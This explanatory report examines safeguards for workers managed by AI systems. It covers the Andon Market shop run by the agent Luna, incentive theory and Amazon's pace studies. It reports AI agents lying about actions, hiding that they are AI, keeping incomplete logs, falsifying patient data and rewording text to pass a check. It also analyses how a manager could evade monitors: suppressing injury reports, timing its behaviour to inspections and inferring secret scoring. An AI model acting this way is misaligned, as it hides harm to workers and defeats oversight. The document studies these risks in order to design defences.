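# Protecting workers under AI managers: pace limits, injury data and human observers that the manager does not control

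## AI managers and the three proposed safeguards

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a supervisor's work, including assigning tasks, scheduling shifts, setting the pace of work, scoring performance and sometimes recommending discipline. A person may still sign the paperwork. The practice spread first in ride-hailing, delivery and warehousing, where a phone or handheld scanner can give workers their next instruction and time how long they take to carry it out.

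The term "AI manager" covers two kinds of system. The older and more common kind is the quota system. Engineers decide what it counts (items scanned per hour, say), managers choose a target, and the program flags workers who fall short. Its developers specify everything it can do in advance, and an auditor with access to the code can read the rule. The newer kind is the AI agent, typically a language model running in a loop. It receives a goal and a set of tools, takes an action, gets the result and then takes another action. Nobody lists its actions in advance, so an agent can draft a lateness policy, message a worker about it, and later grant an exception that no engineer thought of.

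The term AI manager covers both quota programs and agents, so long as the system assigns, schedules, paces or evaluates human work, whether or not a person signs off on its decisions. The operator is the firm that deploys the system and sets its objective. For worker protection, the two kinds differ mostly in the information they can get. A quota program has only the data its engineers supplied, while an agent with email, a browser and a camera feed might detect when somebody is checking on it and might affect what the check finds. An agent's access can range from information that a monitor exists to the ability to rewrite the monitor's records.

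Evidence on agents as managers is thin. The best-documented case is a gift shop.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month. It then gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). According to SFist (2026), Luna was told to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, though the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect one. The store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

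Luna chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours, and it hired the staff, offering some applicants a job after one phone call of five to fifteen minutes. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the credit card, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Staff get their instructions over Slack, the workplace chat program. Luna assigns tasks there, asks for photographs of the shop and changes shifts, as bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* relates from Bloomberg's reporting. A post in Luna's own name, *On Running a Real Business*, describes dozens of decisions a day, changes to employees' schedules among them, that no human approved first. (That is an agent's account of its own autonomy, and it deserves the usual discount.)

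Some of what Luna told people was untrue or incomplete. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists false statements about store actions alongside surveillance of employees. In some job interviews Luna did not disclose that it was an AI, reasoning that disclosure "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Observer reports that Mona, a second Andon Labs agent that runs a café in Stockholm, posed as a human employee of the company when it applied for an alcohol licence. These incidents injured no one, but they weigh against a safety regime that relies on the manager's own reports.

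One worker, who was later dismissed, arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would trigger a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as the company put it, and that Luna did not act on the lateness for weeks. Andon Labs staff eventually told Luna to search for the guidelines and consider whether the worker was the right fit.

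Luna at first proposed only a verbal warning, according to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder. A researcher then pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the full history and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An employee confirmed the firing to Pirate Wires (2026), which also reports that Luna had advised leaving the dismissal conversation to a human.

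Reports disagree on whether the worker had been warned. The Next Web reports that Luna issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training over several months. But TechFeed, citing an earlier Andon Labs post, reports that Luna and Mona gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals between them. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* says an Andon staff member told the agent about previous warnings, which suggests the agent had not given them. Humans at the company may have done so, which would reconcile most of the accounts, but this is a guess. In the passages of its 14 August post that The Star quotes, the company concedes that "we had to remind her to act" but does not settle whether the worker had been warned.

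Luna was mostly lenient. The two agents approved all 26 leave requests they received. In the sharpest message on record, Luna told the worker to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop unattended (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, quoting the same post). One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". A clerk interviewed by IEEE Spectrum calls Luna a "decent manager", though he sometimes ignores its requests to check the back room because he does not want to leave the sales floor (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Other workers, in Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, describe the experience as "nauseating and disgusting", but disliking an AI boss is a different complaint from being overworked.

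The safeguards respond to the worry that a capable AI manager optimising output will overwork its staff. Andon Market does not show this, and Luna was not that kind of manager. Its only commercial target was profit, and by September about $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask somebody to come in.

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the stronger models did so more consistently, though one recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The replays only weakly support Petersson's warning that developers are training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". A human boss would probably have fired this worker much sooner, as Petersson himself said, so the stronger models may simply have been ready to apply a written rule to a clear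 case.

According to TechFeed, Luna formally logged only 6 of the 17 late arrivals at the shop, so anyone relying on its log would have seen about a third of them. That gap favoured the worker, but a gap of the same size in an injury log would work against injured workers. Luna also approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have breached California labour law, which can require premium pay for a seventh consecutive day. Even an easygoing manager can schedule harmful shifts if nothing outside it checks the rota against a rule.

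The workers' protections came from Andon Labs, not from Luna. The company is the legal employer, guarantees the pay, and says "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." Fortune (2026) notes that the company added "For now." An ordinary operator that installs an AI manager to cut costs has less reason to be so careful.

### Principals, agents and proxy measures

Economists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out and usually knows more about its own conduct than the principal does. (AI researchers use "agent" for any software that acts on its own.) Here the operator is the principal and the AI manager is the agent. In the textbook problem, the agent shirks or benefits itself at the principal's expense. Under an AI manager, the harm can fall on a third party, the worker, who did not set the objective and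 cannot change it. An operator that sees output rise may not notice the harm, or may not much care.

The operator wants orders out on time, few mistakes and a workforce that is still healthy next year, but these aims are usually hard to measure. So it gives the manager a proxy measure, a number that is easy to collect and tends to move with the real aim. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that such a number stops tracking the aim once somebody tries hard to improve it.

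In a hypothetical warehouse, pickers collect 80 items an hour, which gives them 45 seconds per item. That is enough time to walk to the shelf, fetch a step for anything stored high up, and ask for help with a heavy box. The operator then tells the AI manager to raise items per hour. At 100 an hour, pickers have 36 seconds per item, and they save the nine seconds by not fetching the step and by lifting heavy boxes alone. The proxy, items per hour, is up 25 percent by the end of the first shift. The back strains are recorded weeks later in a different set of records, if they are recorded at all.

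A little algebra shows where this goes wrong. Let *r* be items per hour, *v* the value of each item, and *H(r)* the hourly cost of injuries at that pace, including what the workers themselves bear. The net value of an hour's work is

*N(r) = v·r − H(r)*

If injury costs climb more steeply as the pace rises, *N* peaks where one more item an hour adds as much in injury cost as it does in value, that is, where *H′(r) = v*. Past that point every further item makes things worse overall and still counts as an improvement on the proxy. A manager rewarded on *r* alone has no reason to stop there. A clumsy one may never reach the peak, and Luna's staff had something like that in their favour. A capable one goes straight past it. (Where the peak lies in a real warehouse is an empirical matter, on which Amazon's own studies of pace bear.)

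Adding injuries to the manager's objective only partly solves the problem, because the manager is penalised for *recorded* injuries, which equal actual injuries multiplied by the share that is recorded. It can lower that number by slowing the work, which reduces output, or by reducing the share that is recorded. It can reduce that share by scheduling people so that they miss the clinic's opening hours, giving the worst shifts to those who report injuries, or simply keeping the log as badly as Luna kept its own. If reducing the share sacrifices less output than slowing the work, an optimiser will tend to find that option, even without malice or instructions to do so.

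Hence the interest in protections that do not pass through the manager at all.

### The three safeguards

A safeguard here is a limit or measurement meant to protect workers regardless of what the manager's objective rewards. A monitor is any device, record, survey or person that reports on working conditions. The three safeguards are a hard limit on pace, injury and feedback data collected by someone other than the manager, and human observers who join teams at random. Nobody appears to have proposed them as a set, and no workplace is known to use all three. Most of the evidence comes from older practices similar to each, such as limits on driving hours, injury registers and unannounced inspections.

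The pace limit consists of a pace cap, which is a fixed maximum amount of work per unit of time that the manager cannot raise, and a release gate, which is a separate system that enforces the cap. People set the cap, and the gate uses it with a running count of each worker's completed tasks to decide whether to release or hold each new task. If the cap is 80 items an hour, the manager can queue 120, but the worker's scanner will show nothing after the eightieth until enough time has passed. The limit should prevent injuries caused by speed itself, such as those from strain or skipped precautions when workers have 36 seconds per item. It acts before anyone is hurt and doesn't require judging the manager's intentions. However, a gate that counts only items doesn't account for their weight, so it treats eighty heavy boxes the same as eighty paperbacks.

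Independent injury and feedback data should reveal harm that the cap does not prevent. The data come from records the manager does not write: clinic visits, compensation claims, workers' own reports of pain or pressure, and recordable injuries, which the law requires employers to log (in the United States, generally those needing more than first aid). Injury rates and patterns of complaint, by team and over time, go to someone with the power to lower the cap, change the manager's objective or switch the manager off. This safeguard is meant to catch harm that builds slowly, that nobody foresaw, or that the manager's own records omit. However, it can detect a problem only after workers are already sore or injured, and in a small team it may take months to distinguish a high injury rate from bad luck.

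Shadowing means placing a human observer, openly or covertly, with an AI-directed team for a shift, with the team and shift drawn at random. The observer reports what the manager told people to do, what they actually did, and how the two differed. An observer can notice things that pace counts and clinic records would miss, such as an instruction that makes sense only if the worker skips a break, or a worker who has learned not to report anything. At Andon Market, an hour on the shop floor would have been enough to learn that Luna kept asking a clerk to remove a loose coaster that was really a built-in electrical cover. Nobody would file an injury report about that request, but this kind of mistake can lead a manager that works from photographs to give a dangerous order. Unlike a fixed schedule of visits, a random draw gives every shift the same chance of being observed, so a manager that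 responds to being watched can't save its harder demands for unobserved shifts, provided that it can't tell which shifts those are.

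## How a manager can see or shape its own monitoring

The other two safeguards need a proviso like the one about random shifts. A release gate does not protect workers if the manager can edit the count of completed tasks, and clinic records are misleading if the manager decides who is free to visit the clinic. Informational control is the manager's ability to see how it is monitored or to shape what the monitor reports.

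### Five access levels

The scale below divides informational control into five degrees. Its ordering is specific to this report and does not come from any standard or published paper.

| Access level | What the manager can do | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knows only that the monitor exists | The manager's instructions mention a worker survey, but it never sees the questions, dates or answers. |
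| 1 | Reads past results | It receives last month's injury count for each team. |
| 2 | Knows or infers when people watch it, and who they are | It can open the site's visitor calendar, which lists a safety inspector for Thursday. |
| 3 | Shapes what the monitor takes in | It writes the rota and can put workers with sore backs on nights, when the clinic is closed. |
| 4 | Can alter the monitor, its records or its rules | It can edit the injury log, or change the number that the release gate enforces. |

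"Knows" here means that the information can affect the manager's decisions. A quota program with the inspection calendar among its inputs is therefore at level 2, even though it has no concept of an inspection.

A level describes how far one manager can see or shape one monitor. Luna kept Andon Market's lateness log itself, which is level 4, but had no evident influence over what the staff told reporters. A manager can also have a higher level of access without the lower ones. For example, a manager that writes the rota has level 3 access to the clinic's data even if it never sees an injury count.

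An operator can withhold the results, the calendar and the log from the manager by changing permissions. The last case is harder to prevent, because deciding who works where and when is the manager's job. Those decisions also determine who can reach the clinic, who has time to fill in a survey and whom an observer will meet, so any AI manager that schedules people starts with some level 3 access.

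### From directives to reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such situations with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram contains a decision, a reward and any other relevant variables, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another. An arrow into the decision marks information that the agent has when it chooses.

In a warehouse with an injury penalty, the intended chain is

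*directives → workers' true condition → monitor's reading → manager's reward*

The directives also affect the reward through output. If the directives can affect the reading only through the workers' condition, the manager can improve the reading only by improving that condition, which is what the operator wants.

A manager's directives can change the injury count without changing how many workers are hurt. For example, if the manager messages the team that "all injury reports will be considered at your next review", workers report fewer injuries even though they are hurt just as often. A manager with level 3 or 4 access can influence the count this way.

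Another unwanted arrow runs from the monitoring schedule to the directives, and level 2 access is enough to create it. For example, a manager that can see an inspector is due on Thursday can set an easy pace that day. The inspector's report would then be accurate about Thursday but would not be evidence of conditions on other days. Better instruments would not help with this problem, though they might well help with a falsified count.

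Level 1 is harder to judge. A manager can learn from past readings which team it is hurting, and a well-designed manager would slow that team down. It can also learn from the same readings which sites report little, or what the operator penalises.

### Value of information and the incentive to control

A variable has value of information if the manager could earn more by observing it before deciding. In the formal definition, one takes the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve, adds an arrow from the variable to the decision, and checks whether that maximum rises:

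*V\*(with the arrow) > V\*(without it)*

Suppose an observer joins one shift in ten, chosen at random. Driving the team hard gains the manager 50 in output per shift, but brings a penalty of 1,000 if the observer is present. If the manager doesn't know the schedule, the expected penalty for a hard shift is 100, which exceeds the gain, so its best policy is never to push. If it knows the schedule, it can push the team on the nine unobserved shifts and gain 450 per ten shifts, while the workers bear the harm.

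Everitt and colleagues also give a test that needs only the diagram. A variable can have value of information if it still carries information about the rewards that the decision can affect, once the decision and everything else the manager already observes are known. Otherwise it has none. An observer's car registration would normally fail this test, but it passes if a camera at the gate lets the manager use it to work out who is on site.

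The definition covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect. It excludes next month's injury count, which the manager's directives affect, but includes last month's count and the inspection calendar. The concept is useful to an operator because it applies to information the manager does not yet have. A positive value means that the manager would use the information if it had it, so the operator can find out what to withhold before switching the manager on.

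The second concept concerns influence. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by way of a hypothetical. Let *U* be the manager's reward and *X* some variable, such as the injury count. Hold everything else as it is, but give *X* the value it would have had under a different decision *d*. If the expected reward changes,

*E[U with X as under d] ≠ E[U]*

and this is so for every optimal policy, the manager has an instrumental control incentive on *X*. ("Instrumental" because controlling *X* is a means to the reward.) For the warehouse, leave the pace, the output and the workers' backs alone, and change only the injury count to what it would have been after that message about reviews. The penalty falls, so the incentive is there.

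In the diagram, an incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The reading is on such a path even in the intended chain. An incentive to control the reading is why an injury penalty protects workers, so it is not a design fault. The operator's task is to make sure that the manager can change the reading only by changing the workers' condition.

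An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), restricts control incentives to variables that the agent can influence, on the grounds that an incentive ought to predict behaviour. Whether a manager has a control incentive over a survey therefore depends partly on its access level. A manager might gain a great deal from a lower count on a survey it cannot influence, but that gain does not help predict what it will do to the survey.

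An AI manager can still benefit from a low injury count even if the count is removed from its reward and sent only to a safety officer who can lower the pace cap. A high count leads the officer to lower the cap, which cuts the output that earns the manager its reward. Everitt and colleagues make a related point when they describe an AI system's possible interest in manipulating its overseer as a control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. Any monitor whose readings affect output gives the manager a reason to influence those readings, unless the manager's reward stops counting output before the effects arrive.

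Their own redesign is more promising. In their example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, which gives it an incentive to change the user's opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user. A warehouse equivalent would penalise the manager for injuries *predicted* from the pace, the weights lifted and the length of shifts, so that it would gain nothing by discouraging injury reports.

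This makes the monitoring depend entirely on the predictor. If engineers fit it to injury logs from sites where a manager has already discouraged reports, it will underestimate injuries. If it leaves out a cause of injury, such as twisting while lifting, the manager has a reason to schedule more of that movement. Even so, a mediocre predictor may work better than an exact injury count if the manager can influence the count but not the predictor.

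Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams of this kind show which incentives can exist but not how strong each one is. If a manager can lower the injury count either by slowing the work or by suppressing reports, predicting which it will do requires numerical estimates of the strength of each incentive.

### When hiding an injury is cheaper than preventing it

A hypothetical site has 10 injuries a month, all recorded, and a penalty of 100 for each recorded injury. Slowing the work would prevent 2 injuries and cost 300 in lost output. Discouraging 2 reports would cost 20, perhaps for a few awkward shift changes.

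Slowing the work and discouraging injury reports would each cut the recorded injuries from 10 to 8 and save the manager 200 in penalties. Slowing the work costs 300, which would leave the manager 100 worse off than doing nothing. Discouraging reports costs only 20, which leaves it 180 better off, so it discourages reports. The log then shows 8 injuries, although 10 people were hurt. Because the log would also show 8 if the manager had slowed the work, an operator who reads only the log cannot tell which it did.

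The following table varies the numbers. The manager may take either option, both or neither, and takes each one that pays.

| Case | Net gain from slowing work | Net gain from discouraging 2 reports | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −100 | +180 | Discourages reports |
| Penalty rises to 200 | +100 | +380 | Both |
| Slowing prevents 5 injuries instead of 2 | +200 | +180 | Both |
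| Slowing costs 10 instead of 300 | +190 | +180 | Both |
| Discouraging reports costs 450 instead of 20 | −100 | −250 | Neither |
| Penalty rises to 200 and discouraging reports costs 450 | +100 | −50 | Slows work only |

An operator that hears of too many injuries will probably raise the penalty. Above 150 per injury, the manager starts to slow the work, but each increase also makes hiding a report more valuable. If the manager could either slow the work or discourage reports, but not both, no penalty would make it choose slower work, because a higher penalty adds the same amount to the value of each, and discouraging reports remains worth 280 more. At the original penalty, it would choose slower work only if slowing cost less than 20 or prevented at least 5 injuries.

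Discouraging injury reports can also weaken the manager's incentive to slow the work, even after someone has raised the penalty for logged injuries. Suppose the discouragement hides a fifth of all injuries, however many there are. An injury that slower work prevents would then have had only a four-in-five chance of being logged, so preventing it reduces the expected penalty by 80 instead of 100. The penalty at which slowing the work breaks even rises from 150 to 187.50.

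The operator gets what it wants only in the last row, which combines a penalty high enough to make prevention worthwhile with a cost of suppression higher than the penalties it avoids. Suppression can cost that much if someone other than the manager keeps a second count. For example, if a comparison with clinic records exposes the missing reports in half of all months, and the operator charges the manager 860 each time, the average monthly cost of suppression rises by 430, from 20 to 450. This works only if the manager can't suppress the clinic records too. It is better still to remove the option of suppression by keeping the manager away from anything that affects whether a worker reports.

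### Keeping the measure secret

Perhaps the operator could keep what it measures secret from the manager. People have long proposed this for human institutions. One version compares it to an unseen exam, where students who can't predict the questions are safest studying the whole syllabus.

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when an employer benefits from keeping incentives opaque. In their model, an employer wants an employee to do two tasks, but only the employee knows which is easier for him. If the employer announces a fixed rate for each task, the employee puts too much effort into the easier one. Offering a menu of such contracts does not solve the problem, because no menu gets both types of employee to work on both tasks.

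In the opaque alternative, the employer commits to choosing at random between two pay formulas, one favouring each task, and the employee decides how to spend his effort before finding out which applies. An employee who dislikes risk will put some effort into both tasks as insurance. He also bears more risk, and the employer must pay him for that. Ederer and colleagues show that some transparent contract does better than the opaque one if the employee has no private information about his preferences, if he is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't need balanced effort much. The opaque scheme does best when the employee only slightly prefers one task to the other, or when he is strongly risk-averse and his performance is easy to measure accurately.

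Keeping monitoring secret costs the operator less when the manager is an AI, because software does not demand higher wages for uncertainty. But the benefit of secrecy depends on the manager being risk-averse, and a system that maximises its expected reward is not risk-averse unless someone designs it to be.

Suppose the operator will score the manager on either strain reports or near misses, decided by a coin toss, at 100 per point of improvement. The manager has 10 units of effort, each of which buys 1 point on strain or 0.9 on near misses. Putting everything into strain earns 1,000 or nothing, an average of 500. Splitting the effort evenly earns 500 or 450, an average of 475. A cautious human might well take the split. A system maximising the average puts everything into strain and ignores near misses, just as it would have done had it known that the two measures counted equally. (A language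 model might happen to behave cautiously, but an operator would have to test for that.)

The operator could score the manager on the worse of the two measures, so that neglecting either one would lower its score. This rule doesn't depend on secrecy, so the operator may as well publish it. Ederer and colleagues consider only simple pay formulas, partly because people struggle to understand complicated ones, but that is much less of an obstacle with software.

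Keeping the choice of measure secret discourages the manager from favouring one real task over another, but it does not deter actions that improve every measure the operator might pick. If strain reports and near misses both come from a log that the manager keeps, tampering with the log is one such action.

Then there is feedback. In Ederer and colleagues' definition, a scheme is opaque only if the agent is uncertain about the weights *when it chooses its efforts*. A manager that has worked out the weights is facing a transparent scheme, whatever the operator believes. Suppose the operator secretly deducts 50 per strain report and 10 per near miss. In March the site has 6 strain reports and 4 near misses, and the manager loses 340. In April it has 3 and 9, and the manager loses 240. Writing *a* and *b* for the secret weights:

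*6a + 4b = 340*

*3a + 9b = 240*

The only solution is *a* = 50 and *b* = 10, so the secret lasted two months. Random noise in the scores would make the values take longer to work out, but a manager running fifty sites gets fifty such equations every month. It doesn't need a copy of the safety report, because it can infer the information from its own reward. An operator that wants to keep a monitor at level 0 therefore can't use the monitor's readings to set the reward that the manager sees.

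The manager can also seek out feedback. If the weights used to score it are secret, it has a reason to try to learn them. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that a large group of AI agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how they were scored.

Choosing the formula at random works better than keeping a fixed formula secret. If the operator tosses a coin each month, after the manager has committed to its rota, the manager can't predict April's result from March's. It may know the two possible formulas and the odds, as the employee in the model does, but not which formula will apply. The manager still needs a reason to care about this uncertainty.

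### Evasion without intent

A manager may weaken its own monitoring without trying to. For example, reported injuries may drop after it moves a team to nights, when the clinic is closed. If it moved the team to meet a delivery deadline and nothing in its reward depends on injuries, the lost reports are a side effect, and the instrumental control incentive is deliberately defined to exclude side effects.

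The manager might also be a quota program that tries many rotas and keeps the ones that score best. Rotas that clash with clinic hours score better because they produce fewer recorded injuries, so the program keeps them even though none of its code refers to the clinic. The program's objective and surroundings create this incentive without a plan or anything resembling a motive. A recommender system can have the same problem. If users click more predictably when they are emotional, a system trained on clicks may end up stirring emotions.

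An AI manager might also reason explicitly that injury reports lower its score and that fewer people will report injuries from the night shift.

An operator can separate the side effect from the other two cases by temporarily removing the penalty on recorded injuries for some randomly chosen teams and watching their rotas. If the manager still favours night shifts, the deadline was probably the reason. If the rotas drift back towards clinic hours, the penalty was the cause. A manager that could tell which teams were in the experiment could spoil it. Telling blind optimisation from deliberate evasion is harder, because the evidence is in the manager's reasoning, and a record of that reasoning is another monitor to which the manager has some access.

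Tests with current AI agents suggest that the deliberate case is plausible. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested twelve language models on 40 simulated office tasks. Each task included a performance target, files and tools, and explicit ethical or safety rules. The share of runs with violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25 percent for most models. Many violations occurred even when the instructions presented the target only as desirable.

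In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 used level 4 access to overwrite the laboratory results of the other 25, reasoning that they "might be data entry errors". In another task, an agent reviewing contracts discovered that an automatic check rejected any report containing phrases like "high risk", so it wrote "elevated concern" instead. It changed the check's input without altering the check itself, as a manager at level 3 would.

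It is less clear than it looks whether any of this was intentional. Li and colleagues separate negligence from intentional violations on a scale of 0 to 5, and count only scores of 3 and above. But language models assigned those scores, and no human checked them. One agent repeatedly rewrote patient-satisfaction scores to reach its target without mentioning in its reasoning any rule against fabrication. Li and colleagues call this "optimization-induced blindness", meaning that the agent overlooks the relevant rule while pursuing its target. The agent behaved more like a program filling a quota than one scheming to deceive, although it was plainly capable of recognizing the violation.

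They also asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards. The eleven models with any violations each rated between 60.9 and 95.7 percent of their runs with violations as unethical. So the models could usually recognise the violation, at least in hindsight. That rules out simple ignorance for most runs, but it does not show what the agent was aiming at when it acted.

Rates in a real warehouse could differ from these, because the scenarios are artificial and designed to tempt the model, and they leave out the long-term memory, lasting relationships and feedback from an organisation that a real manager would have. Rates can also change between versions of a model. OpenAI's GPT models went from 6.3 percent at version 5.1 to 21.2 percent at version 5.5, so an operator that accepts an update without retesting its AI manager can't rely on the earlier result.

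The manager's intent makes no difference to a worker whose injury never reached the log, and closing the route by which the manager's directives affect the readings helps whether or not the manager intended the effect. Intent does matter after the route is closed. A quota program that chooses among a fixed set of rotas can exploit only the gaps in those rotas, so an engineer can find them and close them permanently. An agent, however, may look for another route. Adding a rule to its instructions may help, but the agents in Li and colleagues' tests broke rules that were already in their instructions.

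## Choosing a pace limit and what it counts

Before an operator can use a pace cap, people have to choose the number and decide what it counts. Around 2021 Amazon did much of this work for one warehouse job, and its documents show in unusual detail how a firm can derive a cap. They also contain an apparent mistake that matters to anyone copying the method.

The documents became public through *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. Amazon gave the staff only eight internal documents on pace and injuries, all of which the staff had already identified from testimony in a Washington state case. The report makes a case against Amazon and tends to fill gaps in the evidence with the reading least favourable to the company.

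### Deriving 1,940 picks

The study, Project Elderwand, concerned "Pick", the job of taking items out of shelving that robots bring to a fixed workstation. Its analysts compared the total compression on a worker's lower back over a shift with a recommended threshold. They arrived at a range of 1,690 to 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift and proposed the top of the range as the limit. (The committee never learned how they chose the threshold.)

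Two half-hour breaks leave nine working hours, so the limit is about 216 picks an hour, or one every 16.7 seconds. The average worker made 2,398 picks a shift, which is about 266 an hour, or one every 13.5 seconds. At some sites the count could exceed 3,000 a shift. Three pickers told the committee's staff that Amazon expected 350 an hour from them, and a fourth said 450.

If the load on the back simply adds up from pick to pick, the derivation comes down to one division:

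*maximum picks = compression threshold ÷ compression per pick*

The limit therefore depends on how hard each pick is. Amazon says that its software now steers picks into the zone between the shoulder and mid-thigh, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent. The same threshold allows 2,042 picks if each is 5 percent easier, but only 1,764 if each is 10 percent harder. If a firm sets a cap once and then changes its shelving, stock or packaging, the same cap allows a different amount of strain.

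Elderwand's analysts estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, nerves and joints) by 19.1 percent. They also estimated that injury risk rises by 0.7 to 0.9 percent for every additional 100 items in a shift. These two estimates do not fit together, as some arithmetic on the study's figures shows:

*picks removed = 2,398 − 1,940 = 458*

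*cut in picks = 458 ÷ 2,398 = 19.1%*

*fall in risk at 0.7–0.9% per 100 picks = 3.2% to 4.1%*

So the estimated fall in risk and the cut in picks are both 19.1 percent, about five times the fall in risk implied by the study's own slope. The document also gives 19.1 percent as the amount by which average picks exceed the limit, which is wrong because 2,398 is 23.6 percent above 1,940. Probably somebody either assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks or entered the cut in exposure in place of an estimate of risk. Either way, the figure would not have come from injury records.

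On a more charitable reading, the 0.7 to 0.9 percent might be percentage *points*, in which case 458 fewer picks would lower the risk by 3.2 to 4.1 points. That would be a 19.1 percent fall if the starting risk were between 17 and 22 percent, but the exact match with the cut in picks would then be a coincidence.

The difference matters to an operator deciding whether a cap is worth its cost. At a hypothetical site with 60 such injuries a year among its pickers, a fall of 19.1 percent would prevent about 11, and a fall of 3 to 4 percent would prevent about 2. An operator that expected to prevent 11 injuries and prevented only 2 might well conclude that the cap had failed and remove it.

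The smaller estimate could be too low. If the analysts compared fast workers with slow ones, the fast group probably contained more people who were fit, experienced and uninjured, so the comparison would understate how much speeding up harms an individual worker.

The slope also doesn't show that anything special happens at 1,940. If every extra 100 picks adds roughly the same risk, the injury cost *H(r)* from the earlier warehouse example is close to a straight line over this range, and there is no pace at which it suddenly overtakes the value of the work. The number came from the compression threshold, which is a judgement about how much strain is acceptable. Engineers set many limits this way, and it is a respectable method, but an operator should say that its limit rests on such a judgement.

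Amazon never enforced the limit, and it dropped the software meant to hold pickers to it.

### Soteria, Core AI and the direction of cause

Project Soteria, an earlier and larger Amazon study, looked for the causes of injuries across the whole network. It began in 2020, after injury rates unexpectedly fell 40 percent below their 2019 level in the first months of the pandemic. Its team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks, and tested which of 42 variables explained the drop. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the variables most strongly correlated with injury were customer demand at the site, items processed per hour and the cumulative weight workers lifted.

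At some sites, a worker's injury risk also doubled after a first write-up for working too slowly, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. For an average full-time employee, each additional 15 hours of flexible time off came with a 15 percent lower likelihood of a *reported* injury. The team recommended keeping the pandemic pause on speed-related discipline and testing more generous time off. Leadership rejected both and asked for proposals that would not reduce productivity.

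Soteria called its work a causal analysis, but causes were hard to isolate in the spring of 2020 because several things changed at once. In early March Amazon stopped monitoring rates and made unpaid time off unlimited. Two weeks later it paused automatic write-ups, and on 1 May it restored the limits on time off. The pandemic was also changing what people ordered and who came to work. Some of the apparent benefit of time off could be missing reports, because a worker who can stay home with a sore back may never report it.

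Soteria's team, asked to balance productivity against injuries, also produced a pace limit. It calculated that pickers in robotic warehouses could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries, which is 58 percent above Elderwand's limit of 216. Elderwand's analysts looked for a count that kept the load on the back below a threshold, while Soteria's looked for the fastest pace that kept injuries at their existing, high level. Soteria's limit also required seven other changes, including full staffing, over 600 percent more unpaid time off, and many more write-ups, which the same paper had linked to injury. An AI manager asked for the fastest pace at which injuries don't rise would likewise be free to speed up work while injuries stayed high.

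A third approach limited the time people spent picking, without limiting their hourly pace. In a trial at a Washington warehouse between April and June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in another role, and musculoskeletal disorders among them fell by half. The evidence is thin because the trial covered one site for three months. Picking for three quarters of a nine-hour working day at the site's original 300 picks an hour comes to 2,025 picks, not far above Elderwand's limit, so rotation may in effect have capped daily picks. The hourly rate fell to 260 at first but ended the trial above its starting level.

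In 2022 Soteria proposed testing a delay of 10 to 15 seconds before each new set of shelves reached a picker. Amazon's leadership asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI's economists and scientists reported that Soteria's methods were flawed and that faster workers were injured less often. People averaging 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people averaging 100. They suggested that some workers combine low skill with "frailty", an intrinsic likelihood of injury. Amazon followed their recommendation not to run the trial.

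In its paper, Core AI's team acknowledges that it had no data on the rates workers were *expected* to meet, and that people facing a high target might rush and get hurt. The team could not follow individuals over time, so it compared each worker's pace with injuries reported on the same day. Somebody who hurts a shoulder, slows down and then reports the injury would count as a slow worker who got injured. The committee's staff interviewed a man in Pennsylvania who used to make 212 picks an hour and, months after a shoulder injury, could make 55.

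Soteria and Core AI could both be right about their data. Fast workers may be hurt less often than slow ones because they differ in other ways, and any given worker may still be more likely to be hurt when pushed to go faster. The case for a cap depends on how pace affects the same worker, and Core AI's comparison between workers is weak evidence of that. The delay would have tested it directly, particularly if Amazon had chosen the stations at random.

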